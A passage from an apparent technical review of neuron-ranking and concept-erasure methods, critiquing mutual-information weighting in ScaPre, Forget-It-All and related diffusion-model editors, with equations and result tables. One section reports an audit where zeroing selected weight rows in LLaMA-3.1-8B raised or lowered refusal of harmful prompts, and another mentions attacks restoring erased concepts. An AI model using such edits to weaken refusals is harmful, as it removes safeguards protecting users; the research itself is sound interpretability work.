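- Probeless is Antverg and Belinkov's own ranking by difference in means.

They then paired each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. In more than half of the combinations, a classifier using a random or reversed ranking could outperform the other classifier using its own best ranking. A fair comparison of rankings therefore requires using the same classifier for each. For small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. However, the Gaussian classifier tended to memorise individual words, which raised its accuracy without improving its ranking.

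A ranking that does well on this test shows only that the neurons encode the attribute, meaning a classifier can read it from them. The same is true of the test by Durrani and colleagues, who zeroed neurons only in the classifier's input. To find out whether the model uses the information, Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations inside the model and observed which word it predicted.

Zeroing neurons had surprisingly little effect. In most combinations, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. The rankings made no clear difference, and in some cases a reversed ranking worked better. When errors did appear, they were mostly common words or punctuation, not the same word in a different gender or tense.

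They therefore tried a second intervention, which they call translation. It pushes the chosen neurons towards the average activation for another label:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i\,(q_i(z') - q_i(z))$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $q_i(z)$ is its average for the current label, such as feminine, and $q_i(z')$ is its average for the new label. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2 of M-BERT, zeroing the 50 neurons ranked highest by Probeless caused errors in 1% of predictions, none of which was the right word with the wrong gender. Translating the same 50 neurons caused errors in 49% of predictions, and in 37% the model produced the right word with the wrong gender.

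The next table shows the highest share of such targeted errors that each ranking reached and the number of neurons changed to reach it.

| Attribute and layer of M-BERT | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50 neurons) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

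The Gaussian ranking worked best for a classifier using few neurons, but it was generally the worst for changing the model's output. Probeless did best in most of the M-BERT tests and about as well as Linear in XLM-R. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not the same.

Three random choices of 100 neurons out of 768 would share 1.69 on average. The top 100 neurons from the three rankings shared more than that in every combination, so some neurons ranked high by every method. For Probeless, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and French had 70 in common, while two random choices would share 13 on average.

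However, the intervention test probably favours Probeless. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its label averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences. With the same number of neurons and the same coefficients, it therefore moves the representation further than the other rankings do. Antverg and Belinkov also chose a large maximum coefficient, 8, which can move the top neuron from one label's average past the other's by seven times the difference between them. The effects of such large changes show that later layers respond to these neurons, but not necessarily that they depend on the neurons' ordinary variation.

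### The 2026 audit of neuron selectors

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of selecting neurons in five language models from the LLaMA 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They treated each row of a weight matrix as one unit, which this report calls a channel. They ranked all rows in a model together, set the lowest- or highest-ranked share to zero, and measured perplexity without retraining the model. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step.

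Two of the seven selectors are attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to a chosen output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units, working backwards layer by layer. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the output's derivatives along a path from a zero baseline to the actual values. Consensus averages the two rankings. The other four selectors use the average size of a row's weights, its average absolute activation, Wanda (which combines the size of the weights with the size of their inputs), and a random order. MI was not among the seven, so the audit provides no direct evidence for or against it.

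These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose perplexity was 10.6 before the edit:

| Selector | Lowest-ranked 30% set to zero | Highest-ranked 30% set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 66 | 1.5 million |
| IG | 98 | 1.4 million |
| LRP | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Average activation | 140,000 | 930,000 |
| Wanda | 360,000 | 980,000 |
| Random | 760,000 | 650,000 |
| Size of weights | 1.05 million | 2.0 million |

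The three attribution selectors passed in all five models, where removing the lowest-ranked 30% left perplexities between 66 and 993. With the other selectors, perplexity never fell below 48,000. But passing selectors still did damage, and even with Consensus, the average accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B on eight tasks fell from 67% to 39%.

Eswar and colleagues also compared each method's ranking from 8 text samples with its ranking from 128. The rankings from average activation and Wanda barely changed, with rank correlations above 0.99, while LRP's was the least stable at 0.913. A ranking can therefore be highly reproducible and still fail to identify rows that are safe to remove. An MI ranking that passes permutation tests and holds up on fresh inputs could fail in the same way, because those checks address only sampling error.

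Eswar and colleagues then audited the refusal of harmful requests. Using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they searched for rows that made the model comply with the harmful ones, and zeroed them. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows chosen by the attribution selectors raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Zeroing the rows chosen by average activation reduced refusal of hateful prompts from 49% to 12%.

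To check that particular rows mattered and not just the layers they were in, the researchers zeroed random rows instead, with the same number in each layer. They ran this control for LRP in LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Type of prompt | Refusal with LRP's rows | Refusal with random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
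| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The edits had substantial side effects. On a harder set of harmless prompts, unwanted refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. Medical and legal prompts required zeroing so many rows that the model lost most of its general ability.

LRP and IG both produced refusal, but only 3% to 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were also in the other's. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that the chosen rows are sufficient for the effect, but not that they are necessary or unique. This distinction matters for concept removal because other rows may still produce the concept after an editor has changed a sufficient set.

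The failure of average activation does not show that MI would fail too, because average activation ignores the label. Even in the refusal experiment, Eswar and colleagues compared harmful with harmless prompts for the attribution methods but used only the overall size of average activation. The audit therefore did not test whether an activation score based on the difference between the two groups, such as MI, would have found useful rows. However, LRP and IG also account for what later layers do with a row's output, which MI cannot do.

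### What follows for a ranking by mutual information

The only clearly positive evidence for MI comes from single layers of fully connected ReLU networks. It supports comparing scores within a layer, but not selecting the highest-scoring units across a whole model. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to the key and value channels of a diffusion model, which have no ReLU. None of these experiments ranked units by their on-off MI with a single concept and then measured the loss of that concept separately from the loss of other concepts.

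An ablation test for such a ranking would combine the controls from several of these studies. An editor would zero the top channels in each layer, measure how often the concept still appears, and compare the result with zeroing the same number of random channels in the same layers. Repeating the comparison for related concepts would show whether the edit damages them too. If the original concept still appears, zeroing more channels, or shifting them towards their neutral averages instead, would help to distinguish a poor ranking from a concept that the network encodes redundantly.

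## An editing experiment: mutual information weights in a diffusion model

ScaPre (Scalable-Precise Concept Unlearning) uses on-off MI scores to set how strongly an edit affects each channel of a text-to-image model. Deng and colleagues designed it to remove up to 50 concepts from Stable Diffusion at once by computing new key and value matrices directly, without further training. They call the part that turns MI scores into weights the Informax Decoupler, and claim that it keeps the edit "confined to the target subspace without collateral damage". Readers can use the equations to check whether the edit is confined, and the experiments to check whether it does collateral damage.

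### From scores to weights

ScaPre gives each channel a weight $\alpha_i$, equal to its highest MI score over the target concepts divided by the highest score of any channel. Reproducing the weights would require guesswork, because the paper gives no rule for the "adaptive" threshold, no number of inputs and no list of neutral inputs. It also does not specify whether an input is a whole prompt or a single token. If every token counts, twenty prompts of eight tokens each would give 160 observations, but many of them would be closely related.

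The README that Deng and colleagues published with their code contains example commands with options that the paper does not mention. The command for removing ten object classes sets `--entropy_samples 20` and `--alpha_min 0.8`. The command for larger sets uses `--entropy_samples 30`, `--entropy_bins 20` and `--use_mi_softmask`. The README doesn't define these options, so we can only infer their meaning from their names:

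- If the first option sets the number of inputs, the scores rest on 20 or 30 inputs, few enough for unrelated channels to reach sizeable scores by chance.
- If the bins option sorts activations into 20 levels instead of two, the bias is larger still. The formula for a table with 20 rows and two columns gives 19/60, or 0.32 nats, for 30 inputs. That is nearly half of the highest possible score, although the formula is only a rough guide with so few inputs.
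- If `--alpha_min` sets a lower limit on the weights, they range only from 0.8 to 1, and the least informative channel gets at least 80% of the weight of the most informative one.

None of the commands supplies neutral inputs, so the code presumably creates them itself. The command for removing explicit content includes neither the sample option nor the MI option.

### The equation for the new weights

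ScaPre first looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\operatorname{tr}(WAW^\top) + \operatorname{tr}(W^\top BW) - \operatorname{tr}(WM^\top)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms penalise large weights. $A$ sets the penalty for each direction in the space of text embeddings, and $B$ sets it for each channel. $B$ has the MI weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term equals $\sum_i \alpha_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2$, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W$. The third term pulls $W$ towards $M$, which describes what the layer should do with the targets.

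$A$ is the sum $\lambda I + S + R$. The term $\lambda I$ applies the same small penalty in every direction. $S$ is the sum of $c\,c^\top$ over the embeddings $c$ of all tokens in the target prompts, so it penalises most heavily the directions that many target tokens share. $R$ is meant to deal with overlap between concepts. Let $\sigma$ be the singular value of the target embeddings in a given direction, which is large where they overlap strongly. In that direction, $R$ adds a penalty of $\sigma\,(1-\text{sigmoid}(\sigma))$. This never exceeds 0.28 and is close to zero for large $\sigma$, so $R$ adds almost nothing where the overlap is strongest.

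$M$ equals $V^*C_E^\top$, where the columns of $C_E$ are the target embeddings and the columns of $V^*$ are the outputs that should replace the usual ones. Deng and colleagues say that the replacements are often zero, to make the model forget the targets completely.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$BW + WA = M$$

(Strictly, the derivative is $2BW + 2WA - M$, so the right-hand side should be $M/2$. The factor rescales the whole solution and does not affect the argument below, which uses the printed form.) Because $B$ is diagonal, the equation separates into one equation per row. Row $i$ of $BW$ is $\alpha_i w_i$, row $i$ of $WA$ is $w_iA$, and therefore

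$$w_i = m_i\,(A + \alpha_i I)^{-1}$$

where $m_i$ is row $i$ of $M$. Along an eigenvector of $A$, a direction that $A$ only stretches, the matrix acts as a single number, its eigenvalue $a$. The new weight in that direction is the corresponding entry of $m_i$ divided by $a + \alpha_i$. The table shows the result for an entry of 1.

| Eigenvalue of $A$ | $\alpha_i = 0$ | $\alpha_i = 0.5$ | $\alpha_i = 1$ | Share left at $\alpha_i = 1$ |
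|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 91% |

The MI weight therefore acts as extra shrinkage. A channel with a high score gets smaller weights than a channel with a low score and the same $m_i$. The extra shrinkage has the most effect where the eigenvalue is small. $S$ raises the eigenvalues along directions that the target tokens share, so the MI weights have the least effect in those directions.

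### Whether the weights confine the edit

In the printed equations, a channel with $\alpha_i = 0$ gets the new row $m_iA^{-1}$, which does not contain the pretrained row. If the edit were confined to relevant channels, this channel would keep its pretrained row.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have two coordinates, the only target token has the embedding (1, 0), $\lambda$ is 0.5, and we leave out $R$. $A$ then has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal. The pretrained row is (2, 3), and the replacement output for the target is 1, so $m_i$ is (1, 0).

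| Row | Weights | Output for the target (1, 0) | Output for an unrelated input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Edited, $\alpha_i = 0$ | (0.67, 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Edited, $\alpha_i = 1$ | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |

The row no longer responds to the unrelated input, whatever the MI weight. The same holds in general because each $m_i$ is a combination of target-token embeddings, and multiplying it by $(A + \alpha_i I)^{-1}$ produces another such combination. The edited row therefore outputs zero for any input perpendicular to all the target-token embeddings. With 50 concepts and several tokens for each, few inputs may be exactly perpendicular, but the equation has no term that preserves the pretrained row's response to other inputs. The pretrained matrix can affect the result only if the editor takes the replacement outputs in $V^*$ from it.

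The claim still fails if $W$ is read as a change to be added to the pretrained matrix, because the channels with $\alpha_i = 0$ would then change most. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, an uninformative channel would change by 2 and the most informative one by 0.67.

Earlier methods of this kind tie the edited matrix $W$ to the pretrained matrix $W_0$. TIME penalises the distance between $W$ and $W_0$, and UCE penalises changes in the layer's outputs for a list of concepts to preserve (Bui, 2025, *Erasing Concepts*). With nothing to erase, $W_0$ minimises both objectives, whereas the ScaPre equation gives a matrix of zeros. *Closed Form Concept Erasure* (Zhang, 2026) constructs the change $\Delta W$ so that $\Delta W u = 0$ for chosen directions $u$, which leaves the layer's response to those directions unchanged.

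An editor who wanted MI weights to confine an edit could use

$$w_i = w_{0,i} + \alpha_i\,d_i$$

where $w_{0,i}$ is the pretrained row and $d_i$ is the change that an unweighted edit would make to it. A channel with $\alpha_i = 0$ would then stay as it was. Even so, an edited row would still change for every prompt, related to the concept or not. Zhang's constraint protects particular inputs in all rows, so the two restrictions are complementary.

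### The geometry step

ScaPre has a second step that is meant to preserve the pretrained structure. Deng and colleagues compare $WW^\top$ with $W_0W_0^\top$ using the Bures distance, and move the first partway towards the second. The entries of $WW^\top$ are the dot products between rows, so the matrix determines the rows' lengths and the angles between them, but not which inputs they respond to. For a layer with a single row, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both give 25, so the Bures distance is zero. Yet for the input (0, 1), the first row gives 4 and the second gives 0.

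Zero replacement targets are a useful test case because Deng and colleagues describe them as common. $M$ is then zero, and since $A$ and $B$ make the solution unique, the new matrix $W^*$ is zero too. The second step takes $\Sigma^* = W^*W^{*\top}$ and $\Sigma_0 = W_0W_0^\top$. If $P$ is the square root of $\Sigma^*$ and $Q$ is the square root of $P\Sigma_0P$, the step computes

$$\Sigma^+ = \left(\beta Q + (1-\beta)P\right)^2$$

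where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move. When $\Sigma^*$ is zero, so are $P$ and $Q$, and $\Sigma^+$ is then zero for every $\beta$. The final matrix has to satisfy $\widetilde W\widetilde W^\top = \Sigma^+$, which only a zero matrix does.

This outcome depends partly on an apparent error in the printed formula. At $\beta = 1$ the path should arrive at $\Sigma_0$, but the formula gives $P\Sigma_0P$. If the path started at zero, the standard formula for a path in the Bures distance would give $\beta^2\Sigma_0$, and the rows would regain their relative lengths and angles. But every matrix with that $\Sigma^+$ is equally close to a zero $W^*$, so closeness would not determine which inputs the rows respond to.

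Zero does not minimize the full objective either. For a single weight $w$ with pretrained value $w_0$, the geometry term is $(|w|-|w_0|)^2$. With $M = 0$, the minimum is at $|w| = \beta|w_0|/(a+\alpha+\beta)$, and $w$ can have either sign. The zero matrix comes from solving the problem in two steps with the printed formula.

A value matrix of zeros would make every cross-attention layer return the same output for every prompt, and the images would no longer depend on the text. The edited models still follow prompts fairly well, so the experiments must have used nonzero replacement targets, code that differs from the printed equations, or both. The README lists options that have no counterpart in the paper, such as `--erase_scale 2` and `--bures_iters 1`, which suggests that the code differs, but it does not show whether the code adds a change to the pretrained matrix. Without that detail,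 the equations do not support the claim that ScaPre confines its edits to relevant channels. A direct test would compare each row before and after the edit to check whether the channels with high MI scores changed most, but Deng and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Removing ten and fifty object classes

The experiments measure how the complete method affects images, so they are informative even if the equations are incomplete. Most use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three kinds of measure.

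Target accuracy is the share of images generated for a target class that a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, assigns to that class. Lower values mean more complete removal, but ruined images also lower the value, so it needs to be read alongside measures of image quality. The CLIP score uses a separate model, CLIP, to rate how well images match the captions used to generate them, and higher scores are better. The captions come from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a vision network's representations of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower values are better.

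| Test | Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 classes | Target accuracy | 89.9% | 0.8% |
| | CLIP score | 31.43 | 30.43 |
| ImageNet-Diversi50, 50 classes | Target accuracy | 87.7% | 3.9% |
| | CLIP score | 31.43 | 29.41 |
| | FID | 13.92 | 17.18 |

Imagenette is an existing set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as parachutes and golf balls. After the edit, the classifier recognised none of the images for eight of the ten targets and 4% for the other two, garbage trucks and churches. Deng and colleagues assembled the larger set of 50 classes. In that set, the classifier still recognised dining tables most often, in 19.2% of images, followed by sports cars, in 17.5%.

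Removing 50 classes noticeably reduced image quality. FID rose by 23%, though Deng and colleagues describe it as "nearly unaffected". Part of the fall in the CLIP score may be intended, because COCO captions often mention pizzas, laptops, umbrellas and traffic lights, which are all among the 50 targets. A model edited to remove umbrellas should produce images that match captions about umbrellas less well. Scoring captions with and without target objects separately would show how much of the fall came from other content.

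The comparison with other methods on the 50 classes shows why no single measure is enough:

| Method | Target accuracy | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 87.7% | 31.43 | 13.92 |
| MACE | 78.9% | 31.23 | 17.73 |
| Sculpting Memory | 22.5% | 28.83 | 14.94 |
| ESD | 19.6% | 28.21 | 18.12 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 22.23 | 56.81 |
| ScaPre | 3.9% | 29.41 | 17.18 |

MACE, which trains small add-on modules, kept the CLIP score almost unchanged but removed little. UCE, which like ScaPre computes new key and value matrices directly, removed every target but ruined the images. Sculpting Memory, which trains selected weights through a mask, and ESD, which fine-tunes the model, both removed most of the targets. ScaPre removed far more than either and had a higher CLIP score, though Sculpting Memory had a better FID.

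Deng and colleagues also combine target accuracy and CLIP score into one number, UQ (Unlearn & Quality), and ScaPre ranks first on it in their tests. UQ rescales both measures by their mean and standard deviation across the methods compared, so a method's score depends on its competitors. ScaPre scores 64.1 on Imagenette, but recalculation reproduces this figure only when the comparison includes the unedited model. Without that model, the score is about 67.

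ScaPre's advantage also depends on which methods it is compared with. It removes 50 concepts in about 120 seconds. *SPEED* (Li et al., 2026) reports that its method removes 100 concepts in five seconds and preserves other concepts better than existing methods do. Deng and colleagues cite this method but omit it from their comparison tables.

ScaPre also worked on other kinds of concept. For 50 artists' styles, the CLIP score measuring how much of the style remained fell from 31.25 to 26.51, while FID rose only from 13.60 to 14.37. On 4,703 prompts prone to producing inappropriate images, an automatic detector found 56 exposed body parts, down from 718. Two attacks designed to bring back erased concepts without access to the model's internals mostly failed against ScaPre. A third attack, with full access, often succeeded, but less often than against the other methods.

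### Damage to similar concepts

The most relevant test for a method presented as precise is ImageNet-Confuse5, which contains five groups of five similar classes. In each group, Deng and colleagues removed two classes from the model and checked whether it could still generate the other three. Preserved accuracy is the share of images generated for the remaining classes that the classifier still recognises.

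Average target accuracy fell from 83.9% to 5.8%, and average preserved accuracy from 86.6% to 76.3%. The averages conceal large differences between the groups, which the published figures for individual classes bring out:

| Group | Classes removed | Target accuracy | Preserved accuracy | Loss on preserved classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | Tabby, tiger cat | 83.4% → 16.3% | 86.4% → 82.7% | 3.7 points |
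| Dogs | Golden retriever, Labrador | 85.4% → 6.3% | 87.2% → 83.1% | 4.1 points |
| Boats | Yawl, lifeboat | 79.2% → 3.4% | 81.9% → 75.0% | 7.0 points |
| Fruit | Orange, lemon | 87.1% → 1.7% | 86.4% → 75.9% | 10.5 points |
| Balls | Soccer ball, volleyball | 84.6% → 1.3% | 91.1% → 65.0% | 26.1 points |

Balls accounted for about half of the total accuracy loss on preserved classes. Accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 60.8% for ping-pong balls, from 86.7% to 62.5% for tennis balls, and from 92.5% to 71.7% for rugby balls. The edit was much more precise for dogs and cats. Accuracy for Chesapeake Bay retrievers dropped only about four points, even though the edit had removed two other retrievers.

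Across all five groups, the more completely ScaPre removed the targets, the more it damaged their neighbours. Five groups are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that the trade-off between removal and preservation persists in ScaPre. The tabby, which the classifier still recognised in 23.3% of images, belongs to the group with the least damage.

Shared channels may explain the losses among the balls, since a channel that responds to balls in general could score high for both soccer balls and volleyballs. But Deng and colleagues don't publish the neutral inputs or the channels' scores. The losses could also come from parts of the edit that treat all channels alike.

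None of the other methods came close to this combination on the same test. UCE reduced accuracy on the target classes to 2.9%, but it also reduced accuracy on the preserved classes to 5.6%. ESD left both at slightly over 55%. However, the figures for the other methods have a regularity that the paper does not explain. In all 25 classes, ESD's accuracy is below the unedited model's by a whole number of percentage points, between 24 and 30. The same is true of Forget-Me-Not, with differences of 6 to 8 points. MACE is between 0.9 and 1.2 points below another method, SPM, in every class. Differences between separately generated sets of images would normally be less regular. Until someone reruns these methods, the table is better evidence about ScaPre's own accuracy losses than about its lead over the others.

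### The ablation of the weights

ScaPre combines several components, so its overall results do not show what the MI weights contribute. Deng and colleagues therefore removed one component at a time and repeated the edit for different numbers of target concepts. The table gives preserved accuracy, with the CLIP score for 50 concepts in the last column.

| Version | 5 concepts | 10 | 25 | 50 | CLIP score at 50 |
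|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ScaPre | 85.42% | 83.17% | 76.28% | 72.11% | 29.41 |
| Without MI weights | 82.64% | 79.83% | 60.37% | 55.18% | 27.61 |
| Without the geometry step | 83.21% | 79.64% | 68.72% | 60.43% | 28.40 |
| Without $R$ | 82.94% | 81.23% | 71.48% | 62.59% | 28.80 |
| Without $S$ | 83.76% | 80.92% | 69.35% | 63.87% | 28.60 |

The MI weights made a difference of only 2.8 points for five concepts but 16.9 points for 50, more than any other component. The difference was also large for 25 concepts. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the weights help to protect other concepts. Deng and colleagues give single figures without error ranges, so the small differences for five and ten concepts may be partly due to chance.

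The growth of the effect is hard to reconcile with the printed equation. Adding concepts can only increase $S$, which raises the penalty in any given direction, while the MI weight never exceeds 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, raising $\alpha_i$ from 0 to 1 reduces the new weight to 33% of its value, but with an eigenvalue of 5 it reduces it only to 83%. The MI weights should therefore have less influence in each direction as concepts are added. The growth doesn't contradict the equation, because more concepts also add new directions, but it is another reason to suspect that the code uses the weights differently.

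A more serious gap is that the ablation tables omit target accuracy. An edit can score higher on preserved accuracy just because it removes less of the target. If the version without MI weights also removed the targets more thoroughly, some of the 16.9 points would come from the full version's weaker edit. To rule this out, the researchers would have to adjust the strength of both versions until they removed the targets equally well, then compare preserved accuracy.

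It is also unclear what replaced the weights in the ablation. In the printed equation, removing them means setting every $\alpha_i$ to zero, which removes the extra shrinkage as well as the differences between channels. If the ablation did this, any set of positive weights might have produced part of the gain. Giving every channel the average MI weight would keep roughly the same total penalty and remove only the differences. If `--alpha_min 0.8` does set a lower limit, a uniform weight of 0.9 would be within 0.1 of every channel's MI weight, so a large gap between the results with uniform and MI weights would be surprising.

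Shuffling the weights among the channels would be a stricter control, because it would keep the same set of weights but remove their connection with the concepts. If preserved accuracy at 50 concepts stayed near 72%, the MI scores would not be the reason for the gain, whereas a fall towards 55% would show that it matters which channels get the high weights. Even then, another score might work as well as MI. Gurnee and colleagues found that difference in means chose single neurons for a classifier as well as MI did, and weights based on it would be just as easy to compute here. Deng and colleagues tried none of these alternatives, so their experiment supports including the Informax Decoupler in ScaPre but does not show whether it works because of mutual information.

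## Editing experiments with other scores: shared and entangled units

ScaPre weights a channel by its highest MI score over the targets, so a channel that many concepts share can get as high a weight as one that serves a single target. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026), four of whose seven authors also worked on ScaPre, leaves widely shared units unchanged. Like ScaPre, it removes several concepts from Stable Diffusion without further training, but it sets selected weights to zero instead of computing new matrices, and it works in the feed-forward layers instead of cross-attention.

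### How Forget-It-All scores a weight

Forget-It-All scores single weights, which the paper calls neurons. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input channel $j$ to output channel $i$, the score at one denoising step is

$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert\cdot|\cos(X_j,Y_i)|$$

$X_j$ lists the input channel's activations at all positions, and $Y_i$ lists the output channel's. The first two factors measure how much signal the weight carries. The cosine measures how closely the output follows the input from position to position. If the weight is 0.2 and $X_j$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, the score is 1 when $Y_i$ is proportional to (3, 4) and 0 when it is proportional to (4, −3).

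To connect the score to a concept, Deng and colleagues compare a concept prompt, such as "a golf ball on the table", with a base prompt that describes only the surroundings, such as "a table". With $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ as the average scores for the two kinds of prompt, and $\sigma_b$ as the standard deviation for base prompts, the concept score is

$$S_{ij} = \max(0,\ \mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b)$$

A weight therefore counts only if the concept raises its score by more than the score usually varies without the concept. Each average uses 50 generated samples according to the method section and 10 according to the experimental section, but the number makes little difference, since accuracy on the removed classes was 2.7% with one sample and 1.9% with either 10 or 20.

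Unlike MI, this score depends on the scale of $U$. Suppose a large weight has an average $U$ of 100 for base prompts and 110 for concept prompts, with a standard deviation of 5, while a small weight has averages of 0.5 and 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The large weight ranks higher, with a concept score of 5 compared with 3.5. On-off MI with a midway threshold would rank the small weight higher, at almost 1 bit compared with 0.37 (assuming normal distributions). An editor has some reason to prefer the large weight, since zeroing a weight with little signal changes little. But most of the large weight's signal is also present without the concept, and zeroing the weight removes that too.

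Forget-It-All then combines the scores from the $T$ denoising steps:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_{t,ij} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\left(\text{share of steps at which } S_{t,ij} \text{ is in the layer's top 5\%}\right)$$

The second term favours weights that respond throughout the process over those that respond strongly but briefly. Equal factors do not guarantee that the terms have equal influence, because the share lies between 0 and 1 while $S$ has no fixed scale.

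Finally, a weight must rank near the top both among the weights feeding the same output channel and among all the weights in the layer. For the object classes, the cut-off was the top 0.7% or the top 3%, depending on the class. The selected weights form that concept's mask.

### Sparing the weights that many concepts share

Deng and colleagues report that removing several concepts by zeroing every weight in any concept's mask severely degrades images. Some of these weights, which they call concept-agnostic neurons, respond to most or all of the targets and support image generation in general. Their method therefore zeroes a weight only if it appears in fewer than $\lceil\alpha C\rceil$ of the $C$ masks. They recommend $\alpha = 0.6$ for objects and 0.8 for artistic styles. With ten object classes, the method zeroes weights that appear in one to five masks.

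The appendix reports how many weights the rule would spare at different values of $\alpha$ for the ten Imagenette classes. Subtracting these counts from one another gives the distribution:

| Number of classes that select the weight | Share of all selected weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% |
| 2 or 3 | 17.6% |
| 4 or 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% |

Most of the selected weights are therefore specific to one class, but only in comparison with the other nine. The rule does not measure whether a weight is also used for concepts outside the target list.

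An ablation in the appendix tests the rule itself:

| Weights spared | Share of selected weights spared | Accuracy on removed classes | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Unedited model) | – | 90.3% | 31.42 |
| None | 0% | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| Selected for at least 8 classes | 0.06% | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| Selected for at least 6 classes | 0.65% | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| Selected for at least 4 classes | 2.9% | 5.2% | 29.78 |

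Sparing 0.06% of the selected weights recovers 0.80 of the 3.10 CLIP points lost, with almost no effect on removal. These few weights evidently matter a lot for images in general. But the recommended setting recovers only 37% of the loss, so most of the damage comes from weights that the rule still zeroes. The ablation also doesn't control for weight size. $S$ depends on scale, so large weights may appear in many masks simply because they are large. Sparing an equal number of the largest selected weights would test whether the count adds anything beyond size.

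The paper says the method prunes under 0.3% of weights in total. The appendix gives 0.0616 at the recommended setting, in a column headed "percent". This figure is more plausibly a fraction, meaning 6.2%, because the method selects up to 3% of a layer for a single concept. If so, 0.3% probably refers to the whole model and 6.2% to the layers that the method prunes.

Whether the method spares a weight also depends on the list of targets. If a weight responds to dogs in general and the targets are six dog breeds and four vehicles, the weight appears in six masks and the method spares it, but with five breeds and five vehicles it appears in only five and the method zeroes it. For a single target the threshold is $\lceil 0.6\rceil = 1$, so the rule would spare every selected weight and change nothing. Deng and colleagues report good results when they remove explicit content using a single word,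 such as "naked", so they presumably skip the rule there.

Whether to spare a shared unit or weight it heavily, as ScaPre does, depends on what the targets have in common. The Imagenette classes include a fish, a church and a chain saw, so a weight that is used for six of the classes probably does something general, and sparing it is reasonable. If the targets were ten dog breeds, sparing shared weights could protect the ones that most need changing.

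### What the pruning removed and what it damaged

With the recommended settings, accuracy on the ten Imagenette classes fell from 90.3% to 1.9%, and the CLIP score fell from 31.42 to 29.56. (The ablation tables give 29.46 for the same setting.) ConceptPrune, an earlier pruning method, lowered accuracy to 7.3% with a CLIP score of 27.93, and UCE lowered it to 8.6% with a score of 29.25. Most of the fine-tuning methods had higher CLIP scores but left accuracy on the removed classes between 23% and 78%.

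Deng and colleagues also removed only five of the ten classes, to test how the edit affects similar objects that should remain. Accuracy was 2.1% on the removed classes and 76.7% on the preserved ones, although the five individual figures for the preserved classes average 76.4%. The table omits the unedited model, which scored 94.3% on the same five classes in the ten-class test. The edited model's accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower than that, with drops ranging from 12 points for French horns to 27 for gas pumps. However, no method in the table scored above 78.2% on the preserved classes, not even MACE, which left the removed classes recognisable in 58.5% of images. The unedited model may therefore have scored below 94.3% in this test.

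The location of the pruning made a very large difference:

| Matrix pruned | Accuracy on removed classes | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, second matrix | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | 7.0% | 27.82 |
| Cross-attention keys | 38.9% | 29.74 |
| Cross-attention values | 73.4% | 30.83 |

ScaPre edits the key and value matrices, but zeroing a small share of the weights in those matrices left much of the target content in place. This does not contradict ScaPre's success, because ScaPre recomputes the whole matrices. It means that removing the high-scoring weights in a cross-attention layer may not be enough to remove the concept. The zeroing method's settings may also suit the second feed-forward matrix, which it uses by default, better than the other matrices.

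### Projecting the edit away from entangled features

Leaving a shared unit entirely unedited may preserve part of the target. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the direction of the edit to avoid the features most entangled with the target. It uses sparse autoencoder features from one layer of a diffusion model. That layer was chosen because words for nudity strongly influence the nouns they describe there.

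To find the target features, they multiply how often each feature is active by its average activation size, then subtract the result for harmless prompts from the result for sensitive ones. If they average the size over active inputs only, this equals the difference in the feature's mean activation between the two sets of prompts. They then subtract the target features' contribution from the layer's activations, run the autoencoder again, and record how much every other feature changes. They call the features that change the most "coupled neurons". This ablation identifies features whose directions overlap with the target's, but it does not measure whether those features affect the images.

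Let $h$ be the layer's activations, $d$ the total contribution of the target features, and $P$ the projection onto the directions of the coupled features. The edited activations are

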